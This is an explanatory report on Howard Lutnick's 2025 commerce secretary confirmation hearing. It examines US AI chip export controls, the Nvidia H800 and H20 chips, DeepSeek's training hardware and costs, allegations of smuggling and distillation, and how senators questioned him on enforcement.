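# Howard Lutnick's January 2025 confirmation hearing: DeepSeek, Nvidia chips and export controls

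## What did US chip export controls forbid, and why did DeepSeek put them in question?

Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's nominee for secretary of commerce, testified before the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 29 January 2025. Much of the hearing concerned tariffs and manufacturing, but senators also raised DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new artificial intelligence (AI) model had set off a fall in American technology shares two days earlier. DeepSeek had trained its models largely on chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. By then the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep the best of those chips out of China.

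Lutnick, 63, had led the financial services firm Cantor Fitzgerald since 1991 and had advised Trump closely during the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Takeaways from Lutnick confirmation hearing for commerce secretary*. He had also co-chaired Trump's transition team. He promised the senators he would give up his business interests within 90 days of confirmation.

### The Commerce Department's part in AI policy

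Export controls are rules that ban sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on computer chips.

BIS has several ways to stop a sale. It can put a type of product on its control list, so that anyone shipping it to a given country needs a licence. It can name a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what that company may buy. It can also restrict how a product is used. Since 2022, even fairly ordinary chips have needed a licence if the exporter knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The same rules can cover chips made abroad with American equipment. BIS can put a rule into force before the public has commented on it. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, explains that BIS can also halt particular shipments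 at once by sending the seller an "is informed" letter.

The secretary of commerce oversees all of this. Before the hearing, Axios wrote that the post also mattered because the department runs the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and because Trump had just revoked President Biden's executive order on AI without replacing it. The next secretary would have a large say in which of the government's AI programmes survived.

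### The October 2022 rule and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to monitor its own citizens. It also cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian research and industry to the armed forces. The policy makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up, which is a reason to control the chip itself rather than wait for proof about the buyer.

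Under BIS's definition, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of two conditions.

The first condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. The second was based on a score for computing power. BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Exporters could still apply for a licence above the threshold, but BIS would start from a presumption of denial, which in practice amounts to a ban.

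Nvidia's H100 was well over both limits. Nvidia lists its speed at 8-bit precision as 3,958 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The score excludes sparsity, which halves the speed to about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a score of roughly 15,830, more than three times the limit. The H100's links run at 900 gigabytes per second.

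But a chip that failed either condition could still be exported, and link speed was easier to give up than computing power. Slow links matter mainly when thousands of chips train one model together and must keep passing results to each other, and even then the buyer still has all the computing power. Nvidia had already reduced link speed on the A100, the H100's predecessor. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* described a Chinese version, the A800, with links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

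Nvidia confirmed in March 2023 that it had also modified the H100 into the H800, a version legal to export to China, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* (2023). The company would not say what had changed. Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China* reports that a chip industry source in China told Reuters the main difference was a link speed about half the H100's. Half the H100's speed of 900 is 450, below the limit of 600. The H800 could therefore go to China without a licence, even though its computing score of around 15,000 was well above the limit of 4,800.

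### The October 2023 rule and the H20

In October 2023 BIS issued a second rule, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after concluding that chips below the first limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the link-speed condition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its guide to the changes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed.

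Once that condition was removed, a score of 4,800 alone was enough to bar a chip, and the H800 was barred. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* pointed out that the earlier restrictions had never limited the performance of the processors that Chinese companies could buy.

BIS also wanted to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. Lowering the limit from 4,800 to 1,600 would have done that, but CSET explained that it would also have swept in discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards that the government had no wish to control. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density: the score divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. A high density marks a newer and more efficient design. For chips intended for data centres, the rule then worked like this:

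- A score of 4,800 or more requires a licence, with a presumption of denial for China.
- A score of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more requires the same.
- A score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92 requires the exporter to notify BIS and wait 25 days, during which BIS can refuse.
- A score of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 also requires notice.

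The density measure restricts Nvidia's L4 even though the chip scores only 1,936, about an eighth of the H100's figure. Because the L4 has an area of just 294 square millimetres, its density is about 6.6, which is high enough that it cannot be exported to China without a licence.

Nvidia developed the H20 in response to the new limits. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* published its specifications, with production planned for December 2023. The chip performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, for a score of 2,368, and has a density of 2.9. It falls well short of the first two limits on the list, but misses the third by only 32 points of score and the fourth by only 0.3 of density. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Because link speed no longer counted, the H20 could have the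 full 900 gigabytes per second that the H800 had lost.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing score | about 15,830 | close to the H100's | 2,368 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | about half the H100's | 900 |
| Performance density | about 19 | close to the H100's | 2.9 |
| Under the 2022 conditions | barred | allowed | allowed, as its score is under 4,800 |
| Under the 2023 limits | barred | barred | allowed |

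(The H100's density follows from the H20's figures, because both chips use the same processor design.)

The H20 has much less computing power than the H100, with about 15% of its score. But running a trained model, which engineers call inference, usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 reads memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35. The Institute for Progress put it 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. The 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed. That had become harder to defend by January 2025, when the newest models, including DeepSeek's R1, were using large amounts of inference to reason through a problem before answering.

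None of these designs broke the rules as written, but the H800 and the H20 used loopholes that let buyers obtain controlled computing power. Patrick Moorhead, the analyst in the Tom's Hardware headline, found the suggestion that Nvidia was trying to "skirt" the law laughable, given what the company stood to lose. Smuggling is a separate problem, which BIS tried to address in the same 2023 rule by extending the controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. CSET noted that a Chinese company could still rent time on advanced chips from a cloud provider abroad.

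### The rules Trump inherited

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its AI diffusion rule. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It also introduced the first controls on model weights (an AI model's trained parameters), but only for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

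The rule sorted the world into three groups, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* sets out. Eighteen allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea, were exempt from the limits. About 120 countries faced caps on how many chips they could import. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy none. The aim was to close off the third countries through which chips might reach China. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) advised clients, so the rule's fate lay with the next commerce secretary. (The Trump administration later dropped it.)

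On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump issued a memorandum titled *America First Trade Policy*. In it he told the secretaries of state and commerce to review the whole export control system, recommend how the country could keep its technological edge, and identify and eliminate loopholes. The memorandum did not change any limits on chips, but the next commerce secretary would take office with instructions to look for the kind of loophole that had allowed exports of the H800.

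### DeepSeek's R1 and the week of the hearing

DeepSeek released R1 on the same day. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and build on them. The company said it matched OpenAI's models at a fraction of the cost. Over the following week, a DeepSeek model became the most downloaded in Apple's app store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting the company's value by close to $600 billion. They recovered a little afterwards. On the day of the hearing, the Washington Examiner reported that they were down 15% over five days.

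Investors worried that if a good model needs so little computing, the world may need fewer Nvidia chips. The news also raised questions about export controls, which assume that the best AI requires many advanced chips. A cheap model from China cast doubt on that assumption. If DeepSeek had instead used many advanced chips, it was unclear how it got them.

Some saw DeepSeek as evidence that the controls had failed. Five days after the hearing, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick that "DeepSeek is an export control failure" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They blamed the H800 loophole, lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers that had delayed a fix, and smuggling through Singapore and elsewhere.

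The other reading was that the controls had not yet had time to work. A ban stops new sales but doesn't remove chips already in China. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. In a later paper, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), it found that AI companies have trained leading models on a given generation of chips for roughly four years. On that pattern, an H800 bought in the summer of 2023 would still have had plenty of useful life left in January 2025. When the 2023 rule came out, CSET predicted that Chinese companies would fall back on stockpiles and weaker chips in the short term. DeepSeek's chief executive had also said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

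On both readings, the H800 should never have been on sale, and neither is an argument for selling China more chips. They differ over how much BIS is to blame for the delay. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) had credited the bureau with recognising that its first limits were imperfect and revising them substantially within a year. Warren and Hawley saw that year of delay as the failure.

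How to fix the controls also depends on which chips DeepSeek had. If it relied on H800s and H20s bought while they were legal, the fault lay in the limits BIS had set. If it relied on smuggled H100s, the limits were right but the government had failed to enforce them, and hiring more inspectors and investigators should come before writing another rule.

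## What did Lutnick claim about DeepSeek, and was he right?

Lutnick told Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska that Nvidia's chips drove DeepSeek's model, and that the company had "bought tons of" them and "found their ways around it". He did not say at the hearing which chips he meant. In the same answer he complained that Meta's "open platform" had let DeepSeek rely on it. His language hardened as the hearing went on. He told Todd Young of Indiana that DeepSeek had built its model "dirt cheap", using what it had "taken from us, stolen from us, or leveraged from us". He told Ted Budd of North Carolina, "They stole things, they broke in, they've taken our IP", and John Curtis of Utah that "it's easy to be cheaper if you steal it". Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*, records no evidence from him for any of these claims, and none of the four senators, all Republicans, asked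 for any.

Some of these charges are much more serious than others. A Chinese company broke no US rule by buying an H800 while Nvidia could legally sell it, or by building on a model that Meta gives away. Smuggling H100s or breaking into an American company's computers would be crimes. Distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another, falls somewhere in between.

### What DeepSeek said it used

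DeepSeek had been open about using Nvidia chips. A month before the hearing, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company described training V3, the model on which it then built R1, with a cluster of 2,048 H800s. It worked out the cost by assuming a rent of $2 for each hour that one chip runs:

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
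| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (fine-tuning its answers) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 57 days of work. The $5.6 million is the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek noted that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Because it is a rental estimate, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. It doesn't include the further training that turned V3 into R1. Renting the same cluster for a full year at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $36 million.

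Curtis told Lutnick he was sceptical that the Chinese model was really cheaper and better, but the numbers for the training run itself are plausible. V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 trillion trillion operations for V3. To complete them in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip must average about 340 trillion operations a second. This is roughly a sixth of an H800's top speed at 8-bit precision, which is a believable rate.

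Outside estimates are close to DeepSeek's figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies its own formula to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue estimated that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips. These calculations show that training a model of this size should take about as much computing as DeepSeek reported, but they can't confirm how much it actually used or that the chips were the ones it named.

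The low cost can also be explained without theft. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, about eleven times as many as V3, for similar or worse results. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so most of the gap comes from V3's design, which DeepSeek published.

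### Did DeepSeek get around the export controls?

If DeepSeek bought its 2,048 H800s before BIS barred their export to China in October 2023, both the purchase and the training run were lawful. The H20 was still legal to export there when Lutnick testified, but the H100 had been banned since 2022.

Lutnick's "found their ways around it" could refer to the H800, but in that case it was Nvidia that found the way around the controls, through a gap BIS had left open. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025) took him to be suggesting that DeepSeek itself had evaded the controls. That charge is much more serious, and it remains unproven for V3 and R1.

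The claim does have some basis, however. The 2,048 chips were the cluster for one model, and DeepSeek may have owned or rented many more. Two days after the hearing, SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 of these were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, by its estimate. If that is right, "tons of" was fair, and DeepSeek had access to thousands of H100s, which no one could lawfully have shipped to China. But these figures are estimates, and access can include renting chips abroad, which the controls did not forbid.

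Bloomberg reported on 30 January 2025 that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through firms in Singapore. Warren and Hawley cited that report in their letter to Lutnick, but wrote only that DeepSeek had used H800s "and possibly the more advanced H100", according to the Senate Banking Committee's copy. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. The official published no evidence, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer.

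DePue found traces in V3's published weights that match Hopper chips, but the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same traces, so the weights can't show which of these chips DeepSeek used.

The House Select Committee on China also investigated DeepSeek. In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick, its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that the committee had found in its April 2025 report that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). This wording doesn't establish that DeepSeek got the chips illegally, since it would be true even if DeepSeek had bought all its H800s before the ban.

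The letter's new material concerned Nvidia. Moolenaar concluded from documents the company had handed over that its staff had given DeepSeek extensive technical help, which enabled DeepSeek to get near-frontier performance out of H800s. He did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He wrote that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary commercial customer. He objected to the result because the Chinese military has since begun using DeepSeek's models.

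Two phrases that Moolenaar quotes from Nvidia's records, on the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and on the 2.788 million hours, also appear word for word in DeepSeek's technical report. Nvidia's employees may have been repeating what DeepSeek had published, so the records do little to confirm its figures. They are better evidence of Nvidia's help to DeepSeek. That help complicates Lutnick's demand that China "stop using our tools to compete with us", because an American company had been helping DeepSeek use them.

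### The chips behind DeepSeek's later models

The evidence on DeepSeek's newer models is much stronger. It concerns Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence, and DePue knew of no reports that the government had granted one.

The first allegation came in December 2025, when the news site The Information cited six unnamed sources as saying that DeepSeek was using "several thousand" smuggled Blackwells. Alleyne (2025) wrote in *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'* that smugglers had allegedly set up sham data centres in other countries, then taken the chips apart and carried them into China. She called the report unverified, and Nvidia called the smuggling claims far-fetched.

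In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told reporters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. According to Arab News, the official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would probably remove the technical signs of having used them. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. In response, China's embassy in Washington criticised the "expansive use of export controls", according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

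DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. In November, DePue published a test that anyone with the model's weights can check. Training starts from random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Faint traces of that pattern survive in the finished model. DePue recovered them and searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings for ones that would reproduce the traces.

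The smaller version of V4 matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, and the larger one matched the GB200 or GB300, all of which are Blackwell chips. In a search that size, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. Each of the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell, including both versions of V4, had a best match of at least 49 sigma. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. For the smaller V4, DePue reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips and ruled out the only known alternative, specially configured chips from Nvidia's rival AMD.

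The test identifies only the chip on which a model began. DePue reasonably infers that DeepSeek also trained the model on that chip. This inference counts against another widespread account, mentioned in Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, that DeepSeek has been training on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed that account. DePue estimates that DeepSeek used 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for the smaller V4 and 2,000 to 2,500 for the larger, which fits the "several thousand" in the smuggling report.

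None of this shows how DeepSeek got the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says they were likely smuggled, and if they really are in Inner Mongolia, it is hard to think of another explanation. But a company can use Blackwells without smuggling them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that US officials suspected Chinese companies of using a gap in the rules to buy the chips through subsidiaries abroad. DePue's test can't show whether a Blackwell is in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia.

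The V4 findings make Lutnick's suspicion look more reasonable in hindsight, but they don't make his testimony correct. He was talking about the model that had just shaken the stock market. DeepSeek built that model on V3, and V3's weights suggest it was trained on the older Hopper chips.

### Meta's "open platform"

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and its licence lets others download them, modify them and release the results, subject to some conditions. DeepSeek did this openly with two of the six smaller models it released alongside R1, and put "Llama" in their names. It made all six by training existing open-weight models on R1's answers. The other four started from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

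These small models were by-products. DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch, using a design it had developed for its previous model, V2, and then built R1 on V3. Like every AI company, it also learned from published research, including Meta's, but there is no sign that V3 or R1 contains Llama's weights.

Using Llama in this way was not theft, because Meta offered it to everyone. Lutnick conceded as much when he said the platform "let" DeepSeek rely on it. It was not an export violation either, since even the AI diffusion rule did not restrict open-weight models. One can still argue that American companies should not give such models away, but that is a criticism of Meta and US policy.

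### Distillation and the alleged break-in

Only Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri suggested how DeepSeek might have copied American work. He said the company might have used distillation, asking an American model a million questions and training its own model on the answers. He called this "one explanation", while Lutnick's answers included no such caution.

Companies often use distillation to make a smaller, cheaper model from a large one of their own, as DeepSeek did with R1. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models. In the week of the hearing, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible, but it did not publish the evidence.

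Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek's fullest reply in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They wrote that V3's pre-training data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books. They said some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so V3 might have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, but that DeepSeek had not added such material on purpose. This is plausible, since by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, but it would also be a convenient explanation if traces of OpenAI's models turned up in DeepSeek's.

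Guo and colleagues also describe an experiment on step-by-step reasoning, R1's most impressive ability. They gave the basic version of V3 problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, with no worked solutions to imitate. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If that account is accurate, the model learned to reason mainly by trial and error, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's pre-training data already contained much worked reasoning. For R1 itself, they then added about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning samples that an earlier version of R1 had generated. Outsiders can't check any of this because DeepSeek has not released its training data.

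Later accusations went further. Moolenaar said the House committee's April 2025 report found that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property from frontier U.S. AI firms". In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models through fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek has therefore quite likely distilled American models at some point, but how much that contributed to V3 or R1 is unknown.

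Distillation also can't explain much of the low cost that Lutnick attributed to stealing. Developers normally use another model's answers in post-training, which took 5,000 of V3's 2,788,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2%. Copied answers in the pre-training data might have made the model better for the same money. They might also have saved DeepSeek some of the research and human labour not included in the $5.6 million.

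Lutnick's claim that "they broke in" has the least support. No one has publicly shown that DeepSeek broke into an American company's systems, and Lutnick did not say whose systems he meant. A company can distil a model by sending it many questions through an account, without entering anyone's servers. OpenAI complained that a customer had broken its terms, which is closer to a breach of contract than a break-in. Anthropic's allegation of fraudulent accounts involves deception, but those accounts collected Claude's answers, not its weights or code.

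## How did senators of each party press him on enforcement, smuggling and loopholes?

Lutnick made these accusations before a friendly audience. The Washington Examiner called the hearing "generally nonconfrontational, and at times even jovial", and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called it "a bit of a love fest". Senators spent much of the roughly three-hour hearing on broadband, tariffs and the country's fisheries, which the Commerce Department manages. The tensest exchange came when Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, asked whether Lutnick would cut broadband funding that Congress had approved if Trump told him to. "I work for the President of the United States," Lutnick replied, as Roll Call (2025) reported.

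Axios (2025), whose reporter attended the hearing, found few policy specifics in the discussion, and there were few on export controls too. Senators submitted more detailed questions in writing afterwards. Two senators who do not sit on the committee made the toughest demands.

### What senators asked in the room

Fischer said the United States and China were in a "dead heat" on AI, and asked how Lutnick would address threats from the Chinese Communist Party in technology markets. He promised to be "very strong". He said he was thrilled to oversee BIS and that "when we say no, the answer's got to be no".

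Young asked about the "leakage" of American intellectual property to adversary countries. Lutnick called DeepSeek's conduct "outrageous" and said it "needs to be addressed", but didn't say how. Young replied "Indeed" and moved on to AI standards.

Budd came closest to the real problem when he noted that DeepSeek had "allegedly" trained its model on older chips that complied with the export rules. If so, stopping it would have required tighter rules, not better enforcement. Lutnick answered as though DeepSeek had evaded the controls, and promised to be "rigorous" in pursuing restrictions and enforcing them. Budd did not challenge this and instead asked whether China might have profited by betting against American shares, since he had heard that DeepSeek's parent company owned a hedge fund. Lutnick said he didn't know, but agreed that it was worth looking at.

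Senator John Curtis asked how the United States could "finally get to accountability" for what DeepSeek had done. According to the transcript Curtis's office published, Lutnick answered "reciprocity", meaning that China should expect the treatment it gives American companies. That is a trade policy principle and doesn't help BIS catch smugglers. Curtis also called DeepSeek "TikTok on steroids", but there he was worried about Chinese influence over American users rather than about chips.

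Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Commerce pick backs light-touch regulation in emerging tech policy* (2025) presented lighter regulation as the main theme of the hearing. Export controls were the exception, because Republicans wanted a stricter approach and Lutnick readily promised one. No Republican asked what he would do differently from the Biden administration.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, seemed likely to press harder. In her opening statement, she put BIS at the "top of the list" of Lutnick's duties and said that DeepSeek had just made the job a lot bigger (Senate Commerce Committee, *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce*, 2025). She also urged him to follow Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, in building consensus with the private sector on export controls.

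In her questions, Cantwell mentioned AI and exports but then asked about Trump's meme coins, the clearing of Treasury futures in London, and Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Lutnick's firm had invested in the company behind Tether. Cantwell connected Tether to export controls by saying that analysts thought as much as $19 billion in the currency could involve illicit activity by North Koreans, Russians and Chinese. Lutnick compared this to blaming Apple because criminals use its phones. John Hickenlooper of Colorado later added that Russia had used Tether to buy drone parts. These exchanges were somewhat relevant to enforcement, because smugglers need a way to pay for what they buy, but neither senator asked about chips.

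Other Democrats spent even less time on the subject. Andy Kim of New Jersey mentioned DeepSeek before asking whether Congress should extend the approach of the CHIPS Act to other industries. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois included "fortifying export controls" in a list of good commercial policies, then asked about farming and manufacturing.

No senator asked about chip smuggling in Rev's transcript of the hearing. Dan Sullivan, a Republican from Alaska, was the only one who described traders using a third country to get around a ban, and he was talking about Russian fish that reached the United States through China. Lutnick agreed on the need to get rid of those imports.

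### Would tariffs make export controls stick?

Lutnick made his one concrete proposal in reply to Budd, which was to back export controls with tariffs. Without tariffs, he said, the controls are "like a whack-a-mole model", in which the United States blocks one route and China finds another. He argued that China needs to sell its goods to Americans, so it would have to accept the controls if the United States put that trade at risk. "It's a respect thing," he said. Lawyers at Covington, writing on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech, understood him to mean that the department would use punitive tariffs to make China comply.

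The whack-a-mole comparison fits smuggling well. If BIS blacklists a shell company, its owners can register another, and brokers can move their business to a different country. H800 sales were legal until BIS changed its rule, so the comparison doesn't apply to them, and a tariff would have added nothing.

Lutnick was right that China had a lot to lose, since the United States was the largest national market for its exports. But a tariff penalises a country's ordinary trade, so it would hurt a furniture maker in Guangdong without reducing a chip smuggler's profits. Americans might also bear much of the cost. In a written question to Lutnick, Hickenlooper cited a US International Trade Commission finding that American importers had paid the full cost of Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods.

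Tariffs could therefore reduce smuggling only indirectly, by persuading the Chinese government to stop it. But that government wants its companies to have the chips, so it would stop the smuggling only if it cared more about its exports to America than about its AI industry. No one at the hearing asked Lutnick why it would make that choice.

The idea makes more sense for the countries through which smugglers move chips. Singapore and Malaysia also want access to the American market, and they have much less at stake in Chinese AI. Warren later interpreted Lutnick similarly. In written questions to Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's nominee to run BIS, she wrote that Lutnick saw a role for tariffs in pressuring other countries to stop sales to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

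However, Lutnick also wanted tariffs for many other reasons, including bringing factories home and getting better treatment for American farmers, and a country that expects to pay a tariff whatever it does has little reason to start inspecting chip shipments. Kim warned him that the United States would need its allies to confront China and asked whether tariffs would damage those relationships. Lutnick replied that tariffs on China should be the highest, but that European allies were taking advantage of America too.

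A threat works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by complying. Lutnick told Gary Peters of Michigan that Canada and Mexico would escape a planned tariff if they acted on migration and fentanyl, but he named no equivalent terms for China on chips.

Linking chip controls to tariffs could also weaken the controls, because China could then offer trade concessions in return for looser chip rules. Warren gave Kessler two examples from Trump's first term. In 2018, she wrote, Trump restored the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE's access to American technology at President Xi Jinping's request, despite the company's extensive sanctions violations. In 2019 he ordered BIS to approve a licence to sell jet engines to a company owned by the Chinese military.

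This outcome is avoidable. A government can threaten tariffs to enforce a control while refusing to bargain over the control itself, and Lutnick's insistence that no means no suggests he had this in mind. But the president would have to keep refusing in every round of trade talks, and a commerce secretary can't promise that on his behalf.

### What he answered in writing

Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, gave senators until the end of the next day to submit questions for the record. Lutnick had until Saturday 1 February to reply. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) contains these exchanges on export controls, in condensed form:

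| Senator | Question | Lutnick's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cantwell | How will you get AI export controls right? | Trump has ordered a review, and I can't speak to it before confirmation. The issue is a "top priority". |
| Cantwell | Are you reviewing the AI diffusion rule, and how will you use public comments on it? | I will take "appropriate action in due course". |
| Cantwell | What will happen to that rule? | I am not in a position to predict. |
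| Cantwell | Does BIS need more resources? | Trump asked for more in his first term. I will work with Congress on the right level. |
| Duckworth | How will you keep sensitive materials from bad actors? | I will review BIS's powers and tools closely. |
| Duckworth | Does BIS need more resources? | I will work with Congress to see that it is properly resourced. |
| Hickenlooper | How will you balance security with competitiveness? | This is a "central question", and I will seek views from Congress, industry and the public. |
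| Hickenlooper | What reforms should Congress make to export control law? | I should not prejudge the review. |
| Hickenlooper | How will you improve coordination between agencies and transparency for companies? | The existing process is robust, and I will work to see that it runs smoothly. |
| Hickenlooper | How many more staff and how much more money does BIS need? | I will review its needs. |

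These answers committed Lutnick to very little. Some of his caution was reasonable, since Trump had ordered the review only days earlier and Lutnick had no part in it yet. It was also sensible not to say what would happen to a complicated rule before taking office.

The review is a weaker excuse for Lutnick's answers on funding. Three Democrats asked him about resources, and he gave none of them a figure or a plain yes. Cantwell had pointed out that, according to Raimondo, BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier and twice as many licence requests. Lutnick could have agreed that the budget was too small without prejudging any policy.

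He also left tariffs out of all ten answers. Cantwell's first question and Duckworth's were open invitations to repeat what he had told Budd.

None of the Democrats' written questions mentioned DeepSeek or chip smuggling. Duckworth came closest, citing a 2023 CNN report that a single Iranian drone shot down in Ukraine contained parts from more than a dozen American and other Western companies. Peters and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked about BIS's rules on Chinese connected vehicles. Lutnick promised Peters a review and told Baldwin he would get briefed.

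Cantwell sent Lutnick 109 questions, of which only four concerned AI export controls and more than 20 concerned Tether. Two others bore on how he might treat China. Lutnick had business ties to Chinese state-owned companies through Cantor Fitzgerald and its affiliate BGC, and Cantwell quoted an ethics professor who feared that these ties could give Beijing leverage over him. She asked whether he would avoid discussing China policy with his associates in those ventures. Lutnick replied that he would follow ethics laws and the advice of the department's ethics office.

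In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025), Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, asked in writing what loopholes Lutnick saw in the current controls. Lutnick named none and again cited Trump's review. Moran then wrote that DeepSeek's model was evidence that the steps taken so far were "inadequate", and asked whether Lutnick would work with him on controls that addressed China's military modernisation. Lutnick replied, "Absolutely."

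Moran's last question on the subject, about front companies that buy American technology for Iran, drew the firmest promise in these exchanges. Lutnick wrote that he intended strong enforcement "to be a hallmark of my tenure" and that the department's enforcement teams "must have the resources necessary". This went further than anything he told the three Democrats about funding. Moran chairs the Senate subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, so he was well placed to hold Lutnick to that promise.

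### The Warren–Hawley letter

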